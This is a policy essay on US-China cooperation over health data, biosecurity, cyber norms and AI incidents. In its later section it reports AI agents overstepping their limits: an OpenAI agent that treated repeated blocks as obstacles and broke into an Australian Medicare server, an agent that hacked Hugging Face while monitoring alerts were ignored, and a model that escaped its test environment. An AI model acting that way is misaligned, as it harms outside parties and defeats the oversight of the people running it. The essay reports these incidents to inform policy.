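China also restricts the transfer of genetic samples and data to foreigners. Its regulations on human genetic resources bar foreign organisations from collecting Chinese genetic samples themselves or taking them abroad. They need a Chinese partner and, for most joint research, government approval or registration. Rules in force since July 2023 also require a security review before a Chinese institution gives foreigners sequencing data from more than 500 people.

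China's data-export rules from March 2024 cover ordinary health records. An organisation that exports sensitive personal information on 10,000 or more people in a year must first pass a security assessment by China's internet regulator. Smaller transfers generally need a standard contract or a certificate. CSIS says that working with Chinese data has become harder since the Data Security Law of 2021. The renewed science agreement includes an annex on data transparency and reciprocity that is meant to help, but the annex covers only government data.

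The two countries' thresholds for health records are nearly the same. A project that used scans from 9,000 patients in each country, and no genetic data, would stay below both. That is a small number for training a medical model but could be enough for testing one.

### Why biology is also a shared danger

Some of the AI models that speed up medical research could also help people make pathogens. A model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses can predict which mutations would let a virus escape existing antibodies. Vaccine designers want these predictions to prepare for the next variant, but someone could also use them to try to make a virus more dangerous.

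Scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals demonstrated the equivalent problem in chemistry in a 2022 paper. Their drug-discovery model normally penalised toxic molecules. When they rewarded toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of them, and turning a computer design into a weapon would take much more work. Making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. General-purpose models might supply some of the skill people lack, which is why Knight and Singer wanted each country to test how much models help people with laboratory work.

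Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that AI is already accelerating discovery in medicine and biology, but that many scientists worry it could "lower the technical barriers for harmful biological misuse". Small groups or even individuals might gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Neither country would benefit from that, so Xiao recommends more expert dialogue, better channels for reporting AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Sun Chenghao, a colleague at the same Tsinghua centre, lists both biosecurity and disease forecasting as areas for joint work.

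These are the views of scholars, though well-connected ones. Their centre has held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI with Brookings since 2019 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Xiao says such talks have covered biological risks. But the article does not specify which findings the two sides should exchange, which is the hard part because tests for dangerous knowledge can reveal so much.

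The two countries could more safely start with the companies that make DNA to order. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. This works only as well as the least careful supplier, because a buyer turned away in Boston can try another company in Shenzhen. Under an American policy, researchers with federal funding must buy from suppliers that follow screening rules by 13 July 2027, Harvard Medical School notes, but this doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, such as terrorist groups. If both countries required all their suppliers to screen orders to a common standard, such buyers would find it harder to get dangerous DNA, and the countries wouldn't need to exchange any patient data or biological models.

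Joint laboratory work on dangerous pathogens is much less likely. In July 2026 the US government issued a policy against high-risk life sciences research. The policy restricts experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, as well as certain international work.

### Is biotechnology too much of a contest?

Many American politicians see biotechnology as an industry in which the United States should beat China. John Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China. He welcomed the administration's proposed investment rules in the committee's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), saying, "We cannot afford for American companies to boost China's biotech industry." On that view, sharing even a tumour model that contains no secrets would hurt the United States.

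Companies have mostly reached a different conclusion. *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (Li, 2026) describes a surge in deals that give foreign firms the rights to Chinese drugs. *Chinese pharmaceutical firms' cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that analysts expected such collaboration to continue even after the Pentagon's June listings, because Chinese companies offer lower costs. Each side of a licensing deal can decide whether the exchange is worth the price, but publicly funded research has no price, so an official must judge who gains more.

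The security objection is more serious, at least for genetic data. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urged NIH to protect its genetic repositories from theft and exploitation by Beijing (FDD, 2026). A genome can identify a person and their relatives and cannot be changed after a leak, so it has lasting value to an intelligence service. Human rights are another concern. In October 2026 the United States banned imports from three companies in China's BGI genomics group over alleged ties to forced labour in Xinjiang (House Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies*, 2026).

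Supporters of cooperation reply that narrow projects can leave out sensitive material. In Yicai Global, Zhang Yue excludes military uses from cooperation, which works well for weather and astronomy because the data are about the sky, not people. Materials research is less clear-cut, but much of it is already public. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist who studies quantum materials, told China Daily that Chinese researchers lead the world in many aspects of making and testing them, and that Stanford forbids classified research on campus. Kivelson has an interest in continuing these collaborations, but if he is right about who leads, the United States would lose more than it protected by ending them.

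In medicine the reply is only partly convincing. Leaving out genetic data would make a tumour model safer to share, but also less useful for cancers whose treatment depends on particular mutations. Many American rules also depend on where the partner is, or which list it appears on, rather than on how sensitive the data are. The hospitals could therefore remove every name and genome and still lose their funding because of the Shanghai hospital's location or listing.

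The two governments could reopen some routes for cooperation without abandoning the restrictions. The NIH ban on sending samples to China, for example, exempts transfers that an international agreement authorises, and specifically mentions global health. Washington and Beijing could use this exemption by agreeing on a short list of diseases, approved laboratories and permitted uses.

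## Can rivals cooperate on cybersecurity while they spy on each other?

On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized the internet domains of two hacking platforms. It alleged that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used them against NASA, the Senate, the Federal Reserve and other targets, according to The News International's *China hits back at US ‘state-sponsored’ cyberattack allegations* (2026). Within two weeks, Reuters reported that Washington wanted to work with Beijing on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. American officials had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

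A government can accuse a rival of hacking and still invite it to cooperate because "cybersecurity" covers at least three activities. The first is state operations, such as spying on foreign governments, stealing from foreign companies, and breaking into a rival's power or water systems in peacetime to be able to disable them in a war. The second is crime and other non-state attacks, such as a gang locking a hospital's records and demanding a ransom. The third is repairing flaws in shared software. Hospitals in Boston and Shanghai probably run some of the same operating systems and open-source libraries, and a flaw in any of these exposes both.

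The two governments mostly want opposite things from state cyber operations. However, neither gains from ransomware gangs, and both are safer when developers fix security flaws in widely used software. But each government can also use an unfixed flaw to break into the other's computers, so each has a reason to want some fixes delayed.

### The 2015 pledge

The two governments once agreed to limit state hacking. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2015, he and President Obama pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The White House fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), lists supporting promises. Each side would respond promptly to requests for help against malicious cyber activity, cooperate in investigating cybercrime and report the results.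 Ministers would meet twice a year, and a hotline would handle problems with the requests.

The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Each country's agencies could keep reading the other government's email. Arguably, China could even steal American fighter jet designs, as long as it gave them to its air force and not to a company selling aircraft. Lawfare argues that critics who thought China had duped Obama misunderstood the purpose of such agreements, which is to rule out certain kinds of hacking for the benefit of both sides.

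The best evidence on compliance with the pledge comes from FireEye, an American security company. Among the Chinese groups it tracked, it counted 60 intrusions in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations reviewed this and other evidence in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* and concluded that Chinese-backed hacking had probably fallen overall.

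But the decline began well before the pledge, so the pledge cannot explain all of it. In the two years before the summit, the United States indicted five Chinese military hackers and hinted at sanctions. Xi was also punishing officials who used state resources for private crime and bringing military hackers under central control. According to another Lawfare article, American exposure of the thefts helped Xi discipline his own forces. If so, the pledge held partly because it suited his plans at home.

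FireEye's count may also have missed some intrusions. A US assistant attorney general confirmed that there were fewer attacks, but said they were more focused and calculated. One sceptic told The Christian Science Monitor that any claim of a rise or fall rested on a small sample. Fortune (2016) reported that Chinese hackers had broken into at least two American companies that year and installed back doors, though FireEye saw no evidence that they had taken data. Some of the hackers may have changed targets. According to the Russian security company Kaspersky, Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

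Officials also acted on the supporting promises. They met in December 2015 and June 2016, agreed on how to request help with cybercrime, and practised responding to an imaginary incident. By August 2016, China's Ministry of Public Security had reported that the hotline was working. China also signed a similar pledge with Britain a month after the summit, and the G20 countries accepted the same rule in November 2015. But by 2019, as Brookings noted, reports suggested that China had resumed commercial theft.

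Intrusions into infrastructure have since become the more serious complaint. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group they call Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. The intrusions in the August 2026 case go back to at least 2018, according to an American affidavit described by the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The alleged victims include the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health.

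Beijing denies the charges and makes similar ones. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. In August 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian cited the case as evidence that the United States was preparing for large-scale sabotage, and said Washington had never responded to it (Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear*). Outsiders cannot fully check either account, but both governments have large hacking forces and an obvious military reason to do what the other alleges.

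None of these infrastructure intrusions clearly broke the 2015 pledge, which covered only theft for commercial advantage. At the same summit, the two governments welcomed a United Nations report that included a rule against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure, but hackers who have broken in and are waiting have not damaged anything yet.

### AI and the supply of flaws

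Finding a serious flaw in well-tested software used to take scarce experts a long time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* traces how quickly this changed. An AI model first discovered a previously unknown flaw in 2024. Through most of 2025, each report of such discoveries covered anywhere from one flaw to dozens. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500.

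Two months later Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in six weeks. One flaw, in a code library used on billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine. The library's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

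These are the developer's own figures, but outside security firms checked some of them. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious in open-source software. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. In more than a third of cases, the flaw was either not real or less serious than the model had rated it. Even so, the model found far more serious flaws than human researchers had been finding.

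Other developers are not far behind. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that the security company Aisle had already reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. In China, 360 Digital Security Group said its AI system had found close to 1,000 flaws, including one in Microsoft Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* cautions that Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with a Windows flaw that 360 also claimed.

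AI makes intrusions faster and cheaper for state hackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. *Dark models* (Lee 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. If so, a new version of the 2015 pledge would be harder to check. FireEye could count intrusions because it recognised the tools and habits of particular groups, but an AI agent that writes new tools for every target leaves fewer of these to recognise.

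Chinese officials have the same worry about American models. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China (Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). But the first of the six AI risks on Chen's list was political, and included using AI to fabricate rumours and spread "harmful information". If American negotiators propose joint work on AI security, Beijing may take the term to include censorship.

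Criminals benefit most from open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers. The developer then cannot watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, as it could if the model ran on its own servers. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software. Criminals can use these models to attack Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as American ones, so Beijing also has reason to worry about them.

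### From discovery to repair

Security researchers have a customary procedure for dealing with a flaw, known as coordinated disclosure.

| Step | What happens | Who could exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Discovery** | A person or an AI model finds the flaw, and someone confirms that it is real | The finder, and anyone who has found it independently |
| **Private notice** | The finder tells the software's maker | The same people, and anyone the maker tells |
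| **Repair** | The maker writes and tests a patch, an update that removes the flaw | The same people |
| **Publication** | The maker releases the patch, and the finder describes the flaw | Anyone, against users who have not installed the patch |

By convention, whoever finds a software flaw publishes it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This gives the software's maker a deadline to fix the flaw and gives users time to update.

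AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of free software, who had patched 75. Many of the rest were still well within the 90-day disclosure period, but the maintainers, often volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report.

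A spy agency that knows about a software flaw can use it to break in until users install a patch. Suppose an agency finds a flaw in an email program that people in both countries use. A year of secret access is worth 3 units to its government, but if someone else finds the flaw during that year, the resulting attack will do 20 units of harm to the country. Keeping the secret is then worth 3 − 20*r*, where *r* is the probability that someone else finds the flaw. The agency should stay quiet if *r* is below 15 percent and tell the program's maker if it is higher. For example, secrecy is worth 1 unit at 10 percent and −3 units at 30 percent.

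The numbers are invented, but AI should raise *r* because many people can now run similar models on the same code. The Windows flaw that both 360 and the other researchers claimed may be an example. AI could also make any one secret less valuable to an agency that can quickly find another. Both effects favour disclosure. But an agency that expects others to find a flaw soon has a reason to use it at once. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) compares flaws to raspberries because they go bad fast.

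A secret can also leak. In 2017 unknown hackers published an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in British hospitals and Chinese universities. The public in Britain and China had no say in the American decision to keep the flaw secret.

### Who hears about a flaw first

Since September 2021, China has given companies doing business there 48 hours to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. They also may not give the details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker, according to Binary Defense. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists the two-day deadline.

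Parts of the rule are sensible, since publishing flaws early would help attackers, and a government can use advance notice to protect its own networks. But Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry must share the reports with a national response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security and a military contractor linked to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer. If a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch, these partners could know about it for up to 12 days before users have any protection.

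The Ministry of State Security also has its own database of flaws. Cary and Del Rosso estimated that 151 companies, with a total of at least 1,190 researchers, supply the ministry with at least 1,955 flaws a year, which it "almost certainly" evaluates for use in attacks. The roughly 1,000 flaws that 360 attributes to its AI system would equal about half of that annual supply. In 2017 the head of 360's parent company said that flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

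There is less evidence that the 2021 rule led to more attacks. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rule took effect and called it a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The effect on researchers is clearer. In late 2021, Alibaba's cloud division found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with the company because it had not reported the flaw to them.

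The United States does not require private researchers to report flaws to the government, but its agencies find flaws themselves and keep some of them secret. They decide which to keep through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules that the White House published in 2017, officials from intelligence, military and civilian departments weigh how useful a flaw is against the danger to the public of leaving it open. The rules favour disclosure, but the NSA runs the secretariat. The individual decisions are secret, so the Chinese government cannot tell how many flaws in its own computers the United States has decided to leave open.

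A newer American programme, Gold Eagle, may add to the suspicion. The White House launched it in July 2026 to collect flaws found by AI, remove duplicates and help get patches to those who need them most urgently. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that companies take part voluntarily. This and the programme's focus on repairs distinguish it from China's compulsory system. But according to Steptoe, another law firm, the body behind Gold Eagle includes the defence secretary and the director of the NSA, America's main electronic spying agency, which may make Chinese companies wary of sharing flaws with it.

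These arrangements discourage cooperation in ordinary cases. If an American researcher uses an AI model to find a flaw in a router from a Shenzhen company, the responsible thing to do is tell the company, but the company must then tell the Chinese government within two days. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in Windows is allowed to tell Microsoft but not the US government. The law firm Linklaters warns that multinational companies will struggle to meet the Chinese deadline while also complying with American export rules on cybersecurity information.

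### What neither side will give up

Kevin Werbach, writing for Perry World House, makes the most important objection to cooperation in this area. He thinks the two countries share an interest in preventing catastrophic accidents and misuse of AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But soldiers and spies want many of the dangerous uses for themselves, such as finding unknown flaws to exploit in an attack, persuading foreigners to become agents, and disrupting an enemy's AI systems with planted instructions. He expects neither government to give up these abilities.

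In April 2026, just before the Mythos announcement, Uren (2026) argued in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and US Cyber Command need access to every American AI company's models, because nobody can predict which will be best at hacking next. A joint US–China ban on models that are good at hacking would also remove a tool that defenders need.

The objection therefore rules out any agreement to abandon AI hacking tools, but it has less force against limits on how governments use them. In 2015 China and the United States kept their hackers but agreed not to use them for commercial theft, which seems to have fallen for a time. The former NSA official Dave Aitel argued that greater skill would make cooperation easier: "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING." An agency confident of reaching its most important targets can leave others alone. Segal, who quoted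 Aitel, agreed that the two countries had shared interests in cybersecurity, but thought it very difficult to turn them into concrete cooperation while mistrust was so high.

### Criminals, shared software and protected targets

The more promising proposals leave state spying alone. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* recommends starting with narrow issues on which the two countries' interests clearly overlap. An obvious candidate is attacks by criminals and terrorists, which Hass and Chan wanted the two countries to fight together.

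The American suggestion that AI companies police themselves fits this aim. Suppose a ransomware gang uses a Chinese company's model to find a way into a hospital network and an American company's model to write the ransom demands. Each company sees only part of the crime. If they exchanged the gang's payment details and server addresses, both could close its accounts without revealing how their models work.

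The proposal has two weaknesses. Days after it became public, American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, the likely partners, of industrial-scale distillation. It also does nothing about gangs that run open-weight models themselves. Police would have to trace those attackers, and the 2015 promises on requests and evidence offer a template. Such promises would work best against gangs with no government ties but, as a FireEye manager said of Chinese hackers in 2016, there are many possibilities about "who might be on the keyboard". If the attacker turned out to be a state contractor committing crimes on the side, Beijing would probably not help, and the American request would have revealed how much Washington could see.

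The two governments could do a good deal to protect the software both countries use without sharing information about flaws. Chinese law already lets a researcher notify a foreign maker directly. Beijing could go further and exempt widely used free software from the 48-hour rule until a patch is ready. Washington could promise that flaws reported to Gold Eagle will go only to people who repair them. Neither government could fully verify the other's promise. A safer first step would be for both to pay for more people to write and test patches, because the delays are in repair and everyone can use a published patch. Users would still need to install patches quickly, because attackers can often work out a flaw by studying its patch.

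Putting certain targets off limits is the most ambitious of these ideas because it would restrict the two states themselves. Segal named global financial networks and the basic workings of the internet as systems that both countries want to keep safe. Nuclear command systems are another candidate, since even an intrusion meant for spying could look like preparation for an attack. Power grids are a much less likely choice because each military may want to be able to shut down the other country's grid in a war.

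Violations of a rule based on targets would be easier to prove than violations of the 2015 pledge. To show that China had broken that pledge, the United States had to establish that hackers took trade secrets in order to help Chinese companies. If payment systems were off limits, any state intrusion into one would break the rule, whatever its purpose. Investigators would still have to work out who was responsible, though the incident channel agreed in September 2026 might let them ask the other government about an intrusion.

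Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) reports that Lin Jian, while denying the August allegations, said the two countries should take the lead in observing international rules in cyberspace. A rule against targeting payment systems would be a difficult one to start with. The Federal Reserve, which the US listed among the alleged targets, runs one of the main systems for large dollar payments. If the allegation is true, the rule would require Beijing to stop something it has already been doing, so it would be harder to agree on than joint action against criminals but would also change more.

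## Which AI failures would harm both countries, and what could they do about them together?

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into outside systems nobody had told them to attack, including one belonging to the Australian government. A similar incident between the United States and China could harm both countries without either government wanting it. A rule against hacking payment systems wouldn't prevent such incidents, because it restrains only people who intend to break in.

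The International AI Safety Report, written by scientists from many countries, sorts the risks of advanced AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) uses these categories to propose an agenda for official talks.

| Category | What goes wrong | Joint work that Xiao suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Criminals or terrorists use AI to do harm | List protected infrastructure and unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities; act together against fraud and deepfakes |
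| **Malfunction** | An AI system does something its developers did not intend | Compare testing methods; report incidents; hold regular meetings of technical experts |
| **Systemic risks** | Wide use of AI harms society, even if each system works as intended | Protect children; manage the effects on jobs and education |

The labels are confusing, because most systemic failures belong under misuse or malfunction. If AI puts accountants out of work in Ohio and Sichuan, the two countries have the same problem, but it did not spread from one to the other. Xiao expects jobs and child safety to be the easiest subjects for showing goodwill, which is probably right because the countries can hold a seminar on retraining without revealing secrets. But such a seminar would not help them deal with a runaway agent.

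Other writers, including Xiao, use "systemic" more loosely. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) warns that the two countries could become "joint contributors to systemic, or even existential, risk", referring to military AI, misuse and weak infrastructure. Negotiators who put "systemic risk" on an agenda need to specify whether they mean, for example, unemployment or a blackout.

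### Agents that leave their test environments

The Medicare breach shows how an agent with an ordinary task can end up inside a foreign government's computer. This account combines Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) with the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026):

1. In June, OpenAI researchers asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.
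2. The agent tried to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency and failed.
3. It turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. After repeated blocks, it found a way to make the server follow its instructions without a password.
4. It read program files and settings, retrieved public and non-public data, and wrote a small test file on the server.
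5. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
6. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a mailbox meant for tips from the public. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or set up lasting access, so the breach was much less serious than one in which an agent copies itself from server to server. But nobody had chosen Australia as a target. The agent treated each refusal as an obstacle to its task, and the next workaround it tried happened to go through a government server.

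In July an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had learned of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. The agents also reached other outside parties.

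Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that OpenAI had disclosed a separate case the day before. The company had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

These cases all come from one American developer, but that is little evidence of whose agents are safest. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through old runs, so a company that has reported nothing may not have looked. The Hugging Face case also involved China. Xiao notes that an open model from Z.ai, one of the six Chinese companies accused of distillation, helped to contain the agent.

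### Failures that spread through shared software and markets

An AI failure can also cross borders without any agent misbehaving. If many organisations adopt the same model because it is good and cheap, a bad update or hidden flaw can make it fail for all of them at once. Customers who turn to a competitor may then find that it uses the same model.

Suppose three payment companies each have a 1 percent chance of an AI failure on a given day. If they use different models that fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If they all depend on one model, the chance is one in a hundred.

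In financial markets, one failure can also lead to others because it changes the prices everyone else sees. Suppose American and Chinese investment funds use trading agents built on the same model, and the model wrongly classifies a false report of a major port closure as true. Agents in Hong Kong sell shares, and agents in New York treat the falling prices as more bad news and sell too. Each fund's own trades might look reasonable to its managers.

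How much a country gains from cooperating on an AI failure depends on how exposed it is, as with ordinary software failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. China mostly escaped because few Chinese organisations used the product, so Beijing would have gained little from a joint repair effort.

The two countries may be more equally exposed to flaws in AI models. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. Chinese models handled a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 and a majority by September. These figures overstate the Chinese share of all AI use because OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around. But they suggest that a flaw in a popular Chinese model would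 also hurt American companies.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in the University of Technology Sydney article that both countries have an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains. Both governments are reducing their dependence on each other's technology, which lowers the risk of a shared failure but gives each country less reason to prevent failures in the other.

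An AI failure that harms both countries equally could still leave one ahead if it recovers faster. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, considers a world in which AI accidents are normal and even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive one. This is a strong argument for preparing at home, but it also gives a government that recovers quickly a reason not to help its rival do the same.

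### Accidents that look like attacks

The most dangerous consequence of an AI malfunction may be the other country's response. Xiao's examples are a false warning, a misclassified object and an unintended cyber action by an AI system. The affected country sees the effect before it knows the cause. If it already expects hostility and has little time, it may retaliate against an attack that never happened.

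The Medicare breach raised suspicion of state involvement even between allies. OpenAI had already admitted responsibility when Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, but a journalist at his press conference still asked whether "a state actor" was behind it. Chinese officials would have more reason to ask that about an American AI agent, and an American company's confession might not satisfy them.

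AI failures would be more dangerous if they involved nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* says that serious defence officials in both capitals once suspected the other side of putting AI in or near control of its nuclear weapons, even though everyone knew that AI was unreliable at the time. A few years later, in November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The episode shows that leaders can act on a shared interest even when officials on both sides hold frightening, mistaken beliefs about each other.

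Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements may be easier to reach on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. Traditional arms control has weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. But concern about AI has already led to modest progress. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance*, wants the two governments to adopt measures that make a military AI crisis less likely and others that protect civilians if one happens.

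### Malfunction, crime or state attack?

Suppose an American company asks a test agent to compare the prices of cancer drugs in ten countries. A statistics website run by Shanghai's health-insurance office blocks it. The agent finds a flaw in the server and uses it to write files there, much as the Medicare agent did. But this server also handles payments, and the files crash it.

By eight, hospitals cannot confirm that their patients are insured. By ten, Chinese investigators have found the files and traced the intruder to rented servers in Virginia. American warships happen to be in the Taiwan Strait that week, and at noon officials must advise China's leaders whether to wait, call Washington or strike back.

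| Evidence | Malfunction | Crime | State attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the intruder took** | Data related to some task | Data that criminals can sell or hold for ransom | Passwords and maps of the network, or nothing |
| **What it did next** | Continued the task or stopped | Demanded money | Went quiet, or caused more damage at a useful moment |
| **Who rented the servers** | An AI company, in its own name | Someone with a false name or a stolen card | A false customer, or a real company acting as cover |
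| **Who else it attacked** | Scattered victims, perhaps some American | Anyone with money | Mostly important Chinese targets |

The Shanghai server holds some of this evidence, but the best evidence about the customer and the other victims is in the United States. Beijing would need Washington to find out:

- who rented the servers, and whether that customer runs AI agents;
- what instructions the agent had, and what it did that night;
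- whether it is still running, and who can stop it;
- whether it broke into anything else, particularly in the United States.

Washington could not answer without help from Beijing. It would need:

- the exact times and network addresses, so that the cloud company can find the account;
- copies of the files the intruder left behind;
- a description of what has failed, and whether anyone is in danger;
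- notice of any Chinese counter-operation, which American defenders might mistake for a separate attack.

Both governments would have to disclose sensitive information to answer. Beijing would reveal which server failed and roughly how to break into it, and Washington an American company's customer and how quickly it can trace such a customer. The agent might still be active while officials decide what to disclose.

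Some answers are much more useful than others. Suppose Chinese analysts initially put the probability of a state attack at 40 percent, and of malfunction and crime at 30 percent each. Washington then sends a log of a routine drug-price test that went wrong. The analysts would expect such a log in 90 percent of malfunctions and 10 percent of crimes, and in 30 percent of state attacks because an attacker could forge one. The probability of a state attack therefore falls to (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 29 percent.

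Suppose instead that Washington can show the agent damaged an American hospital and a German insurer on the same night, and both victims confirm it. If the analysts would expect this in only 5 percent of state attacks, and the other figures stay the same, the probability that this was a state attack falls to about 6 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why officials should first exchange evidence that is hard to fake.

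Washington may not know what happened either. In the Medicare case, the prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to send its email. A direct line between leaders could have removed at most the last nine days of delay. In the Shanghai scenario, an American rule requiring developers to monitor their agents and report a breakout within hours would probably help more than a direct line.

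RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence. Governments in the exercises relied on whatever the developer chose to share, and international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. These were simulations in Europe, so they only suggest what might happen between Washington and Beijing, where negotiations would probably be slower. RAND also runs exercises that simulate a meeting of the most senior US national security officials after a sudden advance in AI.

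The right official may be hard to find, too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security. The engineer who can interpret the agent's log may therefore not be the official who can call off a retaliation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking" before a crisis. Regular talks would at least teach each side whom to call, and that the other side is sometimes being honest when it says it doesn't know yet what happened.

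### What each joint measure would reveal

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum to define incidents, exchange routine information, agree on notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Other proposals go further and call for joint research and testing.

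| Measure | What the two sides would do | What they would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Common definitions** | Agree on what counts as an incident and how serious it is | Little beyond what each government worries about |
| **Exchange of testing methods** | Compare ways of finding dangerous abilities or behavior | How testers get results, and what they cannot yet detect |
| **Shared incident records** | Keep a common file of failures and near misses | Embarrassing failures, and sometimes unrepaired flaws |
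| **Research on human control** | Study how to oversee, correct and shut down AI systems | Findings that may also improve models |
| **Pre-release testing** | Test new models for agreed dangers before release | Anything from a short summary to the model itself |

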